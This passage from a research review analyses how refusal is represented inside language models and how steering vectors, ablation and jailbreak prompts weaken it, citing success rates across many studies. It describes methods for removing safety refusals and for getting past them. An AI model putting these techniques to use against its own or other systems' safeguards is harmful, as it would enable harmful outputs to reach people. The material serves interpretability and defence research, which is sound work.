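Models also decline harmless requests that they haven't been told to refuse. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories, including crime, hate speech, professional advice, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions with missing information. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

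Adding any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more, whether the request was harmful or harmless. The directions differed mainly in how the model worded its refusals. A direction from requests that treat the model as a person led it to stress that it is not human, and one from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as one shared control knob. However, at the strength they report for Gemma, the model refused 92% to 100% of harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of harmless ones, so differences between directions would be hard to see. Their tests at lower strengths are more informative. The non-safety directions from one dataset needed slightly more strength to reach full refusal but showed the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones.

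Ablation separated the directions more clearly. In Gemma, ablating the direction from any one category reversed at most 14.1% of refusals across a mixed test set, but ablating a direction computed from all 11 categories reversed 81.1%. This mixed direction reversed 69.5% in Llama 3 8B and 87.1% in Qwen 7B. Averaging over many kinds of refusal may cancel their differences and leave what they share. Consistent with this, an analysis with sparse autoencoders found a small core of features common to the categories and a longer list tied to particular topics or styles. However, the direction from general safety prompts reversed only 1.8% of refusals in Gemma, far below what other studies achieve with similar directions, so these results may depend heavily on the choice of prompts and layer.

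In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared three reasons for a model not to answer: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful. They used matched pairs of prompts that differed only in the relevant phrase. For example, they asked when the 2006 film *Casino Royale* came out, then removed the year to make the question ambiguous, since more than one film has that title. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real novel with an invented one. They computed each direction from 64 pairs and worked mainly with Qwen3-4B.

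Each direction could increase or reduce its own kind of abstention. Matched pairs also gave stronger steering than prompts from unrelated collections, the usual source for refusal directions. At the layers where steering worked best, the cosine similarities were 0.19 between harm and missing knowledge, 0.16 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. These are low, but the cosine similarity of two random vectors the size of this model's activations (2,560 numbers) would typically differ from zero by only about 0.02.

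Because the directions overlap, subtracting the harm direction also reduced abstention on the other two kinds of question, although subtracting the ambiguity direction barely reduced refusal of harmful requests. For example, when asked who played an invented film character, the unsteered model was uncertain, but with the harm direction subtracted it named an actress who does not exist. A similar effect may explain the lower TruthfulQA scores after refusal ablation, since an edit that makes a model less likely to decline could also make it less likely to say that it does not know.

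### Separating harm from refusal

Arditi and colleagues left open whether their direction represents refusal or the harmfulness that leads to it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that models represent the two separately and at different tokens. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last marker token before the reply. To distinguish harmfulness from refusal, they examined harmful requests the model accepted and harmless requests it refused.

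Activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model was about to refuse at the last marker token. Harmful requests that the model accepted therefore resembled other harmful requests at the first position and requests the model was about to answer at the second. Refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second, and adding either one made models refuse harmless requests.

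To test whether the two directions have different effects, the researchers followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The first half of this result is convincing, because a vector that only produced refusals should not make the model say "Certainly". The second half is weaker, because "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request but also a refusal-like word that the refusal direction might promote directly. The model could therefore say "No" even if its judgement of harm had changed. In the comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a blog post about the work, a reader asked whether a "No" here was a refusal at all. One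 of the researchers replied that the direction may act shallowly, by producing refusal words whose meaning depends on the context.

If models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, removing refusal may leave their judgement of harm in place. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts weakened the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed strong, and that fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed the harm signal. The later *HARC* (2026) also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both directions before the reply begins, so some attacks may weaken the harm signal too.

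A surviving harm signal could still help a company detect harmful requests that its model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies requests by the model's activations. It correctly classified 75% of the requests that had jailbroken Qwen2 through persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. The detector offers little protection against someone who has downloaded the weights, because they can run the model without it.

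### Steering models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects refusal steering in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench that the unsteered model refused, and computed directions at two token positions, the end of the user's instruction and the end of the chain of thought.

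| Direction taken from | Steering during the answer | Chain of thought | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of instruction | Yes | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| End of chain of thought | Yes | Original, held fixed | 43% |
| End of instruction | Yes | None | 70% |
| End of instruction | Yes | Written anew under steering | 94% |
| End of instruction | No | Taken from a steered run | 48% |

The token position made little difference, but the chain of thought mattered a lot. Steering failed on more than half of the requests when the original reasoning, which had already led to a refusal, stayed in the model's context. Removing that reasoning raised compliance to 70%. The main comparison has no unsteered run without a chain of thought, so some of that rise could come from removing the reasoning alone.

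Yang and colleagues conclude that this split between activations and text makes reasoning models more resistant to editing activations alone. That resistance would matter little to an attacker with white-box access, who has no reason to preserve the original reasoning. Steering from the start, so that the model also writes new reasoning, reached 94%. Itai and colleagues found that steering had nearly the same effects in Qwen3-4B whether its reasoning mode was on or off.

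The researchers got the 48% in the last row without steering, by giving the model reasoning that it had written in a steered run. Part of the effect of an activation edit can therefore persist through text alone, at least in this one model and for someone who can replace its chain of thought.

### Vectors from a single example

The usual method averages over dozens or hundreds of prompts, but a single prompt can be enough to find a vector that suppresses refusal. The blog post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors optimised on one prompt each to make a chosen reply more likely or the refusal less likely. Of 24 such vectors for Gemma 2 2B, the best had an attack success rate of 96.9% on the HarmBench test set, but only three exceeded 70%, and results varied widely with the training prompt.

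The 96.9% is the best of 24 scores on the test set, so it partly reflects selection. The researchers avoided this problem with Llama-3.1-8B by optimising one vector and adjusting it only after reading replies to a few separate validation prompts. That vector then reached 93.1% on the test set. Starting each reply with a few compliant words, without steering, reached only 30.0%, so the vector did more than make a particular opening more likely.

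So a single example can yield a vector that generalises, but most examples may not. This variation is a minor obstacle for an attacker with white-box access, who can try several examples and check a few replies with little effort.

### Several directions and robustness

How several refusal directions affect robustness depends on how the model combines them. An attacker can remove either of two signals if refusal requires both, but has to remove both if either can trigger refusal alone. Refusal of harmful requests looks closer to the first case, because ablating one direction so often stops it. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several independent directions works better than ablating one, which suggests some redundancy, but ablating four is hardly more work for someone who already has the weights.

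Text can suppress at least one of these signals. Wollschläger and colleagues used GCG, the automated search for attack strings, with the added goal of suppressing one of their independent directions. The resulting strings greatly reduced the direction's presence in the activations and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating it did.

The number of refusal directions does not by itself determine how well a model resists prompts in general. A disguised request could keep a model from detecting harm, in which case none of its refusal signals would appear, however many it has. A model with a single refusal direction could still resist prompts well if text that suppresses the direction also tends to ruin the request. Developers who train a model to spread refusal over more dimensions would therefore still need to test it against prompts.

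## Why do random and harmless directions also weaken refusal?

Refusal can fail even when the added vector has no connection with it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random vectors to the activations of open chat models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Without steering, the models complied with none of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. With a random vector, the rate of harmful replies rose to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. (The first version of the paper, from September 2025, gave 2% to 27%.)

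If random vectors also weaken refusal, we can learn less about refusal from a successful steering attack than it seems. The attack may succeed because refusal is unusually fragile, or because a large enough disturbance disrupts many behaviours at once.

### Random vectors and features with harmless labels

Korznikov and colleagues used long random vectors. In their main tests, they steered at the middle layer with vectors 0.75 times the average activation length there for Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.5 times for Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B. They chose these strengths because the models still did well on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, where Llama's score fell by less than 1%.

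The researchers tried 1,000 random vectors on each of the 100 requests. Across all these trials, 4.6% of Llama's replies and 3.8% of Qwen's were harmful. Llama's rate was 13% for requests about fraud and deception, but only 0.1% for those about economic harm. The judge model had instructions to count incoherent replies as safe, so gibberish does not explain these figures. The researchers also read 100 of the replies that the judge had labeled harmful, and disagreed with six of the labels.

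Stronger steering did not always produce more harmful replies. On a single request, the share of harmful replies from Llama reached 18% when the steering vector was twice as long as a typical activation. Falcon3's share peaked at 3%, with a vector 0.75 times as long as a typical activation, and fell at higher strengths as its replies became incoherent.

The researchers also steered Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder. In a like-for-like comparison on one request, features produced harmful replies 1 to 4 percentage points more often than random vectors did. Across all 100 requests, features produced harmful replies 4.6% of the time on average, the same as random vectors, but the researchers added the features at a later layer, where random vectors have less effect. The most harmful features had labels such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options". A feature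 for Portuguese made the model reply in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it answer a request it had refused.

Steering with 817 of the 1,000 features made the model comply with at least one harmful request. Of these features, 353 worked on at least five requests, and the most effective worked on 35. A feature that worked on a request in one category was often little more likely than average to work on a request in another. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that developers cannot filter out dangerous features by testing them on a few requests.

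That conclusion is a little too strong, because some features must be much more dangerous than others overall. If every feature had the same 4.6% chance of breaking each request, about 99% of them would break at least one, and a feature that broke 35 would be practically impossible. A developer who tried the worst feature on 20 random requests would almost certainly notice the problem, but the same test would probably miss a feature that breaks only one or two requests in a hundred.

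### Is the overlap with the refusal direction accidental?

Korznikov and colleagues reject the simplest explanation, that some random vectors happen to point against the refusal direction Arditi and colleagues identified, and the geometry mostly supports this rejection. In the 4,096-dimensional activation space of Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed one averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. Fewer than 2 random directions in 1,000 would have a cosine beyond ±0.05, yet 387 of the 1,000 random vectors made Llama comply with at least five harmful requests.

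The researchers also compared the 30 most harmful features with the refusal direction and found a mean cosine of 0.027. For the seven features they list individually, the cosines range from −0.022 to 0.024, which is about what random directions would give. Four of these cosines are positive and three are negative, whereas all seven should have the same sign if the features worked by cancelling the refusal direction.

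A vector with a small cosine to the refusal direction can still push activations noticeably along it if the vector is long. A vector 0.75 times as long as a typical activation, with a cosine of 0.016, moves the activation along the refusal direction by about 0.012 of its typical length. If harmful and harmless prompts were a tenth of the typical length apart along this direction, the push would cover 12% of the gap, which might be enough to make the model answer a request it was already close to answering. So the cosines alone don't rule out a small contribution from overlap.

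One of the researchers has also conceded that real activations are not spread evenly across the space. The figure of 1/64 for random vectors still holds, because the researchers drew those vectors evenly. But how much a push matters depends on its direction, since activations vary widely along some directions and hardly at all along others. The 1/64 figure is also a poor guide to autoencoder features and difference-in-means vectors, which come from real activations and so may well overlap with the refusal direction more than a random vector would.

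The poor generalisation is better evidence against overlap. If every successful vector weakened the same signal, the model would first stop refusing the requests with the weakest signal, and a vector that worked on a hard request would usually work on the easy ones too. Korznikov and colleagues found only a faint version of this pattern. Wollschläger and colleagues found that refusal has several directions, but this does little to support the overlap explanation, because a five-dimensional region would typically capture only √5/64, or about 3.5%, of a random vector's length.

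A random vector could also weaken refusal without overlapping the refusal direction. The layers of a Llama model rescale each activation to a standard size before using it. Adding a perpendicular vector 0.75 times as long as the activation makes the total √(1 + 0.75²) = 1.25 times as long. Rescaling then shrinks the original activation, including the refusal signal, to 80% of its former size. With a vector twice as long as the activation, it shrinks to 45%. This would weaken everything the model represents at that layer, so it would be general damage rather than a flaw in refusal. It can't fully account for the effect, because it doesn't explain why different vectors break different requests. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that steering interferes with how the early and middle layers determine whether to refuse, since random vectors had much less effect in late layers.

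### Vectors that do overlap with refusal

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They audited vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness and survival instinct, in Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. To build each vector, they ran the model twice on each of a set of multiple-choice questions, once with the answer that shows the trait and once with the opposite answer, and averaged the difference in activations across questions.

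The researchers tested these vectors on JailbreakBench requests, both plain and inside two simple jailbreak templates. One template specifies how the model should begin its reply, and the other forbids the usual wording of a refusal. On plain requests, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points. With a template, the changes were often above 30 points and ranged from a fall of 50 to a rise of 57. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made the attacks more successful. Steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them less successful, which would be hard to predict from the vector's name.

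Li and colleagues attribute these effects to overlap with the refusal direction. For each model, they compared vectors' cosine similarity to that direction with their effect on attack success. Under the template that dictates the opening, the correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models. Attacks succeeded more often with vectors that pointed against refusal and less often with vectors that pointed along it. Qwen 3B, the smallest model, showed this relationship on plain requests and under the other template, but not under this one.

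Those correlations are very high, but each is based on only nine vectors. Li and colleagues also report that the relationship is steeper in larger models, and infer that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. That inference is weaker, because their formula multiplies each vector by a fixed number without first scaling the vectors to the same length, so the same setting may push one model harder than another.

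They then tested the cause by removing from each steering vector the part that lies along the refusal direction. If overlap with that direction were the whole explanation, most of the effect should have disappeared, but it usually shrank by only 15% to 25%. In Qwen 14B, under the template that dictates the opening, the average change in attack success fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. Overlap with the refusal direction therefore predicts very well which vectors will raise attack success, but it accounts for only a modest part of the increase.

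Li and colleagues offer two explanations for the remainder. Refusal may involve further directions, which the edited vector still affects, or later layers may rebuild the component that the researchers removed. A workshop paper listed by MCML, the Munich Center for Machine Learning, provides some evidence that a single direction can matter more than these results suggest. It describes an optimised direction whose removal from a steering vector restores safety while largely preserving the intended effect. However, a direction optimised to restore safety may not be the one the model normally uses to refuse.

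General damage does not explain the audit's main result well. Damage should weaken refusal whichever way a vector points, but reversing these vectors roughly reversed their effects, so vectors that had helped the attacks now hindered them. By contrast, Llama-2 7B's MMLU score does show damage, because it fell in both directions, from 59.6% without steering to between 51.1% and 56.0% under each of three trait vectors.

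The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they mostly concern different vectors. A sycophancy vector comes from contrasting giving people what they want with holding back, so its overlap with refusal is unsurprising. Random vectors and the most harmful autoencoder features hardly overlap with refusal. The studies also used different prompts. The largest effects in the audit came from requests that already contained a jailbreak, while Korznikov and colleagues used plain requests that the unsteered models always refused.

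A trait vector's overlap with the refusal direction seems to determine whether it strengthens or weakens refusal, and to explain much of the difference between trait vectors. Random vectors must weaken refusal for some other reason, which may also contribute to the 75% to 85% of the audit's effect that remained after the refusal component was removed. The main disagreement is over how far either explanation extends. Li and colleagues expect theirs to hold for other kinds of steering, but the results for random vectors are a reason to doubt that.

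### Steering against over-refusal

Refusal training can make models turn down harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and some researchers use steering to correct this. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five steering methods on four models to see whether this can be done without also making the models answer harmful requests. The training examples for the vectors included harmful requests paired with refusals, so that the steering would preserve justified refusals.

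The table gives the results for difference-in-means steering. For the last column, Goyal and Daumé put each of 25 jailbreak prompts in front of each of 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 tests per model. Llama Guard 2 judged whether the replies were harmful.

| Model | Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests answered | Safe replies to plain harmful requests | Safe replies to harmful requests with a jailbreak |
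|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Steering had its intended effect, and most models still refused plain harmful requests. But the share of safe replies to jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method. A developer who tested only plain harmful requests would have missed most of this drop.

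The pattern makes sense if jailbreaks leave harmful requests close to the boundary between refusing and answering. Suppose a model refuses when an internal score is above zero, and a harmful request scores 5 on its own and 1 with a jailbreak. Steering that lowers every score by 2 brings these to 3 and −1, so the model still refuses the plain request but answers the one with the jailbreak. Goyal and Daumé found something like this in Qwen2.5 7B, where the activations of harmful requests with a jailbreak were markedly closer to those of harmless requests than the activations of plain harmful requests were.

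On this account, steering also weakens refusal of plain harmful requests, but those refusals have enough margin to withstand it. The researchers also tuned the steering strength so that the model would still refuse plain harmful requests while answering harmless ones, but they didn't tune it for jailbreaks. Their choice of strength therefore explains part of the contrast between the two columns.

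One of the five methods computes one direction for over-refusal and another for justified refusal, and explicitly removes their overlap from the first. In Llama 3.1 8B, safe replies to jailbreaks still fell by 25 points. This agrees with the audit, in which removing the refusal component also left most of the harm in place.

### Comparison with random vectors of the same size

Goyal and Daumé compare each steered model with the same model unsteered. That is the right comparison for a developer deciding whether to use the vector, who only needs to know whether it makes the model less safe, not why. But it doesn't show whether the harm comes from the vector's direction or from adding any vector that large.

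Researchers need a random-vector baseline to tell whether steering reveals a weakness specific to refusal or damages the model generally. They draw many random vectors of the same length as the vector under study and add them at the same layer and tokens, with the same requests and the same judge. Only the difference in results between the studied vector and the random vectors is evidence about the studied direction.

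In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two vectors that a developer might use to make a model more useful. One made the model more compliant, and the other made it reply in JSON, a structured data format. On the 400 text requests in HarmBench, compliance steering raised the rate of harmful replies from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3 8B, and JSON steering raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2 7B.

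The compliance result is not very surprising, because Xiong and colleagues computed that vector by contrasting refusals with compliant replies to harmless instructions, so it is close to a refusal direction with the sign reversed. The JSON result is more interesting, because a data format has no obvious connection with refusal. But 11.5% is within the range that Korznikov and colleagues got from random vectors, though in other models. If random vectors of the same length also gave about 11% in Llama-2 7B, the result would not be evidence of an effect specific to JSON. If they gave 1%, the JSON vector would have a specific effect worth investigating.

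Xiong and colleagues explain both results by proposing that steering shifts harmful prompts towards the region of harmless ones. In a two-dimensional projection of the activations, compliance steering moved 60.8% of harmful prompts across the dividing line and JSON steering moved 58.2%. Despite these similar figures, compliance steering did the most damage to safety, so crossing the line in this projection is a poor predictor of whether the model will answer. Testing random vectors would also be useful, since they might move many prompts across the same line.

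A baseline needs more than one random vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, 387 of 1,000 random vectors broke refusal on at least five requests, so testing only one could easily give a misleading figure. Ablation also needs a different control from addition. Ablating a random direction from an activation with 4,096 numbers typically subtracts a vector only about 1/64 as long as the activation. Leung's finding that ablating a random direction left refusal intact is therefore compatible with the finding that adding a long random vector weakens it. A fairer control for ablation would change the activation by as much as removing the refusal direction does.

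The refusal direction has a much larger effect than random directions. Ablating it nearly eliminated refusal phrases in Llama-3 8B, while steering with long random vectors produced harmful replies only 4.6% of the time in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the refusal direction also made models refuse harmless requests, which is hard to explain as damage to the model.

It is harder to tell whether refusal is more fragile than other trained behaviours. The unsteered models in the random-vector experiment refused every request, so any change in their refusal rate had to be a decrease. To show that refusal is especially weak, researchers would need to test the same random vectors on other behaviours that start near 100%, such as replying in the language of the question. They would also need to count how often the steered model starts refusing harmless requests. The stable MMLU scores are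 some evidence that the damage is not general, but a model may still be able to choose one of four answers under a disturbance that would disrupt a longer reply.

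## Do prompt jailbreaks change a model internally the way steering does?

A prompt attack changes a model's activations indirectly, through the text it adds. If successful prompts work by weakening the refusal direction, then ablating that direction imitates them, and researchers can learn about prompt attacks by steering. Steering is a poor guide to prompts that get past refusal in other ways. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts do weaken the direction, and infers that ablating it simulates the worst a jailbreak could do.

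A jailbreak might weaken the refusal signal just before the reply by interfering with refusal itself. It might instead keep the model from detecting that the request is harmful, so that the signal is weak for the same reason it is weak on a harmless request. Ablation reproduces the weak signal in both cases, but not the events that led to it.

### One attack string in one small model

Arditi and colleagues studied one attack string that made Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests when appended to them. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the attack string, and with a random string of the same length to test whether adding any text has the same effect. For each run, they measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activation at the last token.

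The similarity was high for the plain requests and stayed high with a random string added. With the attack string added, it fell to roughly the level measured for 128 harmless requests.

To see how the string did this, the researchers studied attention heads, the units in each layer that copy information from selected earlier tokens. They picked the eight heads that added most to the refusal direction on harmful requests. These heads normally attend to the request, but with the attack string in place, they attended mostly to the string and added much less to the refusal direction. This shift in attention may explain why the model failed to refuse. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) studies the effect token by token, measuring how much the attack string contributes to the marker tokens before the reply.

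Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one string and one model. Their measurements show that the refusal signal fell when the attack worked but don't establish that the fall caused the attack to work, although their ablation results make this likely. They note that their findings conflict with earlier work by Andy Zou and colleagues, who found that attack strings hardly changed a model's representation of harmfulness. Both findings could be right if models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, as Zhao and colleagues argue.

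### Four attacks with a similar average effect

Yu, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, tested whether other attacks have the same effect. They applied four attacks to 400 HarmBench requests and ran them on Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The attacks were GCG, repeated rewriting by a second language model, a genetic algorithm that evolves prompts, and a fixed set of human-written templates.

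For each attack, the researchers kept the prompts that succeeded and computed the average shift in activations:

s = (mean activation with the attack) − (mean activation on the same requests without it)

They then compared the shift s from each attack with the reversed refusal direction. In all three models, the shifts from all four attacks aligned with it far better than chance at every layer except the earliest.

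This is good evidence that the attacks have something in common, but averaging can make them look more alike than they are. Whatever is particular to each prompt tends to cancel out, even if the attack depends on it. For example, suppose the first coordinate is refusal, and two prompts shift the activation by (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). Each shift has a cosine similarity of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the reversed refusal direction, but their average, (−1, 0), has a cosine similarity of 1.

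Yu and colleagues also ran a causal test in which they repeated the successful attack prompts but reset the component along the refusal direction to its average value on the original requests. The attacks then mostly failed, and the replies did not get worse in other ways. An attack that succeeded without weakening the refusal signal would still have worked, because the reset would have changed very little. The result therefore suggests that few of these attacks succeed that way.

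Stopping jailbreaks by restoring the refusal direction does not show that the attacks share a mechanism from start to finish. Adding this direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it should also stop an attack that works by making a harmful request look harmless. Yu and colleagues describe weakening the refusal direction as a "universal mechanism", but their test would give the same result if the attacks worked in different ways and all ended up weakening that direction.

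They also found attacks that their account does not cover. After they trained Llama-3 8B to refuse even with the direction removed, GCG could still break it, often with strings that led the model to reply in another language or in very informal English. The researchers had computed the direction from ordinary English instructions and suspect it misses part of what the model uses in other contexts.

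### Blocking one jailbreak with another

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, first posted in 2024, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) derived steering vectors from jailbreaks. They tested seven chat models with 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked on a model, they took 282 requests, subtracted the activation without the jailbreak from the activation with it, and averaged the differences. The average is a jailbreak vector, which represents how that type of jailbreak changes the activations.

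If different jailbreaks work in the same way, subtracting one type's vector should also stop the others. In the four models that were easier to jailbreak, the vectors did resemble each other, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. The researchers then took 20 successful examples of each type, subtracted one vector at a time at the middle layer, and counted how many examples still worked. They also tried a random vector of the same length, and a version of each jailbreak vector from which they had removed the harmfulness direction. These are the average success rates for five of the models, where every example had succeeded before steering:

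| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same vector without harmfulness | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

The jailbreak vectors stopped nearly all the attacks, including ones that look nothing like those the vectors came from. For example, a vector from GCG's unreadable strings blocked jailbreaks written in ordinary sentences. Random vectors also stopped some attacks, but they added noise, and occasionally the reply no longer addressed the question. The Llama 2 row is less certain than the others because it covers only 37 examples.

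Ball and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks share a mechanism, and that in most of the models they work largely by making the prompt seem less harmful. The middle column of the table supports this, because removing the harmfulness direction from the vectors made them much less effective at blocking jailbreaks. The vectors still did better than random ones, so the jailbreaks have more in common than their effect on harmfulness. In MPT 7B, removing the harmfulness direction made almost no difference.

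The blocking result has the same weakness as Yu and colleagues' restoration test. In most of the models, the jailbreak vectors point away from harmfulness, so subtracting one makes any prompt seem more harmful, and adding harmfulness can make a model refuse harmless questions. Part of the blocking may therefore be a general push towards refusal, which would stop a jailbreak however it worked. Counting the harmless requests that the model refuses under the same subtraction would be one way to check. The subtraction also lowered the MMLU score of Qwen1.5 14B, where blocking was almost perfect, by 16 percentage points.

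Lower harmfulness doesn't fully explain why jailbreaks succeed, because the jailbreaks that lowered it most weren't the most successful. Jailbreaks that ask for a poem lowered it more than most others but succeeded on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. In Qwen, one persona jailbreak lowered it relatively little but succeeded about 96% of the time. Ball and colleagues left out attacks that use many examples or several turns of conversation, and say these may work quite differently.

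### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024). They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the prompts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. (They report 10,800 attempts, which is 300 more than 35 × 300. The extra 300 may be the requests without any attack.) They used a HarmBench judge model to classify which attempts succeeded.

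The researchers analysed the results with probes. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts something about them, in this case whether the jailbreak will succeed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

where x is the activation, w and b are numbers fixed by training, and σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Such a probe can use only one direction, w. Kirch and colleagues also trained non-linear probes, which are small neural networks and can pick up on combinations of directions. All the probes used activations at the last token of the prompt, so they made their predictions before the model had written anything. For the main experiments, the researchers averaged these activations over all layers.

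When the test prompts came from the same attack methods as the training prompts, the probes' accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth. Accuracy on the unseen method averaged under 70% in most cases and often fell below chance. The probes transferred consistently better on Ministral 8B, which has no explicit safety training. Non-linear probes had the same trouble with unseen methods as linear ones. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt.

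That conclusion doesn't follow directly, because a probe can predict success without detecting what causes it. Attack methods differ greatly in how often they work, so a probe can do well just by identifying the method. Suppose one method succeeds on 60 of 100 requests and another on 5 of 100. If we keep all 65 successes and a random 65 of the failures, a probe that predicts success for every prompt from the first method and failure for every prompt from the second will be correct about 81% of the time. Such a probe would detect nothing about why either method works, so we would expect it to transfer poorly to a third method, even if all three worked by weakening the same refusal signal.

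How far this applies to the actual probes depends on the balance of successes and failures for each method in the training data. It would also help explain the scores below 50%, because a probe that predicts the same outcome for every prompt from an unfamiliar method will do worse than chance if most of those prompts have the opposite outcome.

Kirch and colleagues tested whether the probes had found anything causal by using them to steer. With a linear probe, they added a multiple of w to the activations, as in ordinary activation addition. With a non-linear probe, they adjusted each activation in small steps until the probe's prediction changed, so the direction of the edit could differ between activations. They tested both methods on 100 plain harmful requests, at strengths that hardly affected MMLU scores. The best non-linear edits nearly doubled the rate of harmful replies, and edits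 in the other direction reduced it by more than a short round of safety fine-tuning did. Linear edits had smaller effects.

So the non-linear probes detected something that affects whether a model complies. But the requests in this test contained no jailbreak, so the result doesn't show that jailbreak prompts change the same features. The weakness of the linear edits is also weak evidence against a single refusal direction, because the direction w that best predicts success across a mixture of attacks may not be the one that best controls refusal. Ablating a refusal direction does much more than double the rate of harmful replies to plain requests.

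### Refusal and success are different outcomes

The studies also disagree partly because they measure different things. Yu and colleagues and Ball and colleagues looked at what successful attacks had in common. Kirch and colleagues asked what distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones, and an attempt can fail without a refusal. The model might misread a request in an unusual spelling, or give an answer too vague for the judge to count as a success. When Nguyen and colleagues tested a translation attack, for example, few replies contained a refusal phrase, but very few were harmful.

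An obfuscated prompt of this kind could remove the refusal signal completely and still fail. Even a probe that measured refusal perfectly would then wrongly predict success. A weak refusal signal could therefore be present in nearly all successful jailbreaks and still be a poor predictor of success for some kinds of attack.

### What different kinds of attack do to harmfulness and refusal

*HARC* compares how attacks affect the refusal and harmfulness signals, which helps to separate attacks on refusal from attacks on the model's recognition of harm. Its main results are for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Prompts that give the model a persona weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong. Prompts rewritten by another model had a weak harmfulness signal, but the refusal signal was still active. Requests hidden in code weakened both signals and ended up close to harmless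 prompts.

Ablating the refusal direction is most like the persona attacks, because in both cases the model can still represent the request as harmful but fail to refuse it. It is less like an attack that keeps the model from recognising the harm. The harm signal returned for the persona and rewriting attacks once the model began its reply, but by then the model had already started to comply.

It isn't clear why the rewritten prompts succeeded if the refusal signal was active, especially since *HARC* elsewhere says that successful attacks suppress refusal. The result also seems to conflict with that of Yu and colleagues, who used the same rewriting method and found a shift away from the refusal direction. Token position may explain the conflict. Yu and colleagues took their direction from the last token of the user's turn, and Zhao and colleagues found that the end of the request represents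 harmfulness more than refusal. So what Yu and colleagues call the refusal feature may be largely a harmfulness signal, in which case the two studies agree about rewriting.

*NeuroBreak* (2025), which presents a tool for inspecting how a model's neurons respond to jailbreaks, found a similar division in a case study. Three attacks that put a template in front of the request avoided triggering refusal through a shared pathway, while an attack that rewrites the request used a different one. This was one expert's analysis, so it is only weak support.

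Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that the reason a jailbreak works can differ from prompt to prompt. Their method starts with a successful jailbreak and a plain version of the same request, which the model refuses. It copies activations from the plain version into the jailbreak, changing one sparse autoencoder feature at one token in each step, and picks the change that should bring the start of the reply closest to a refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, about six such changes were enough on average to make the model refuse. Two earlier methods, which apply each change to every token, usually failed even after 20 changes.

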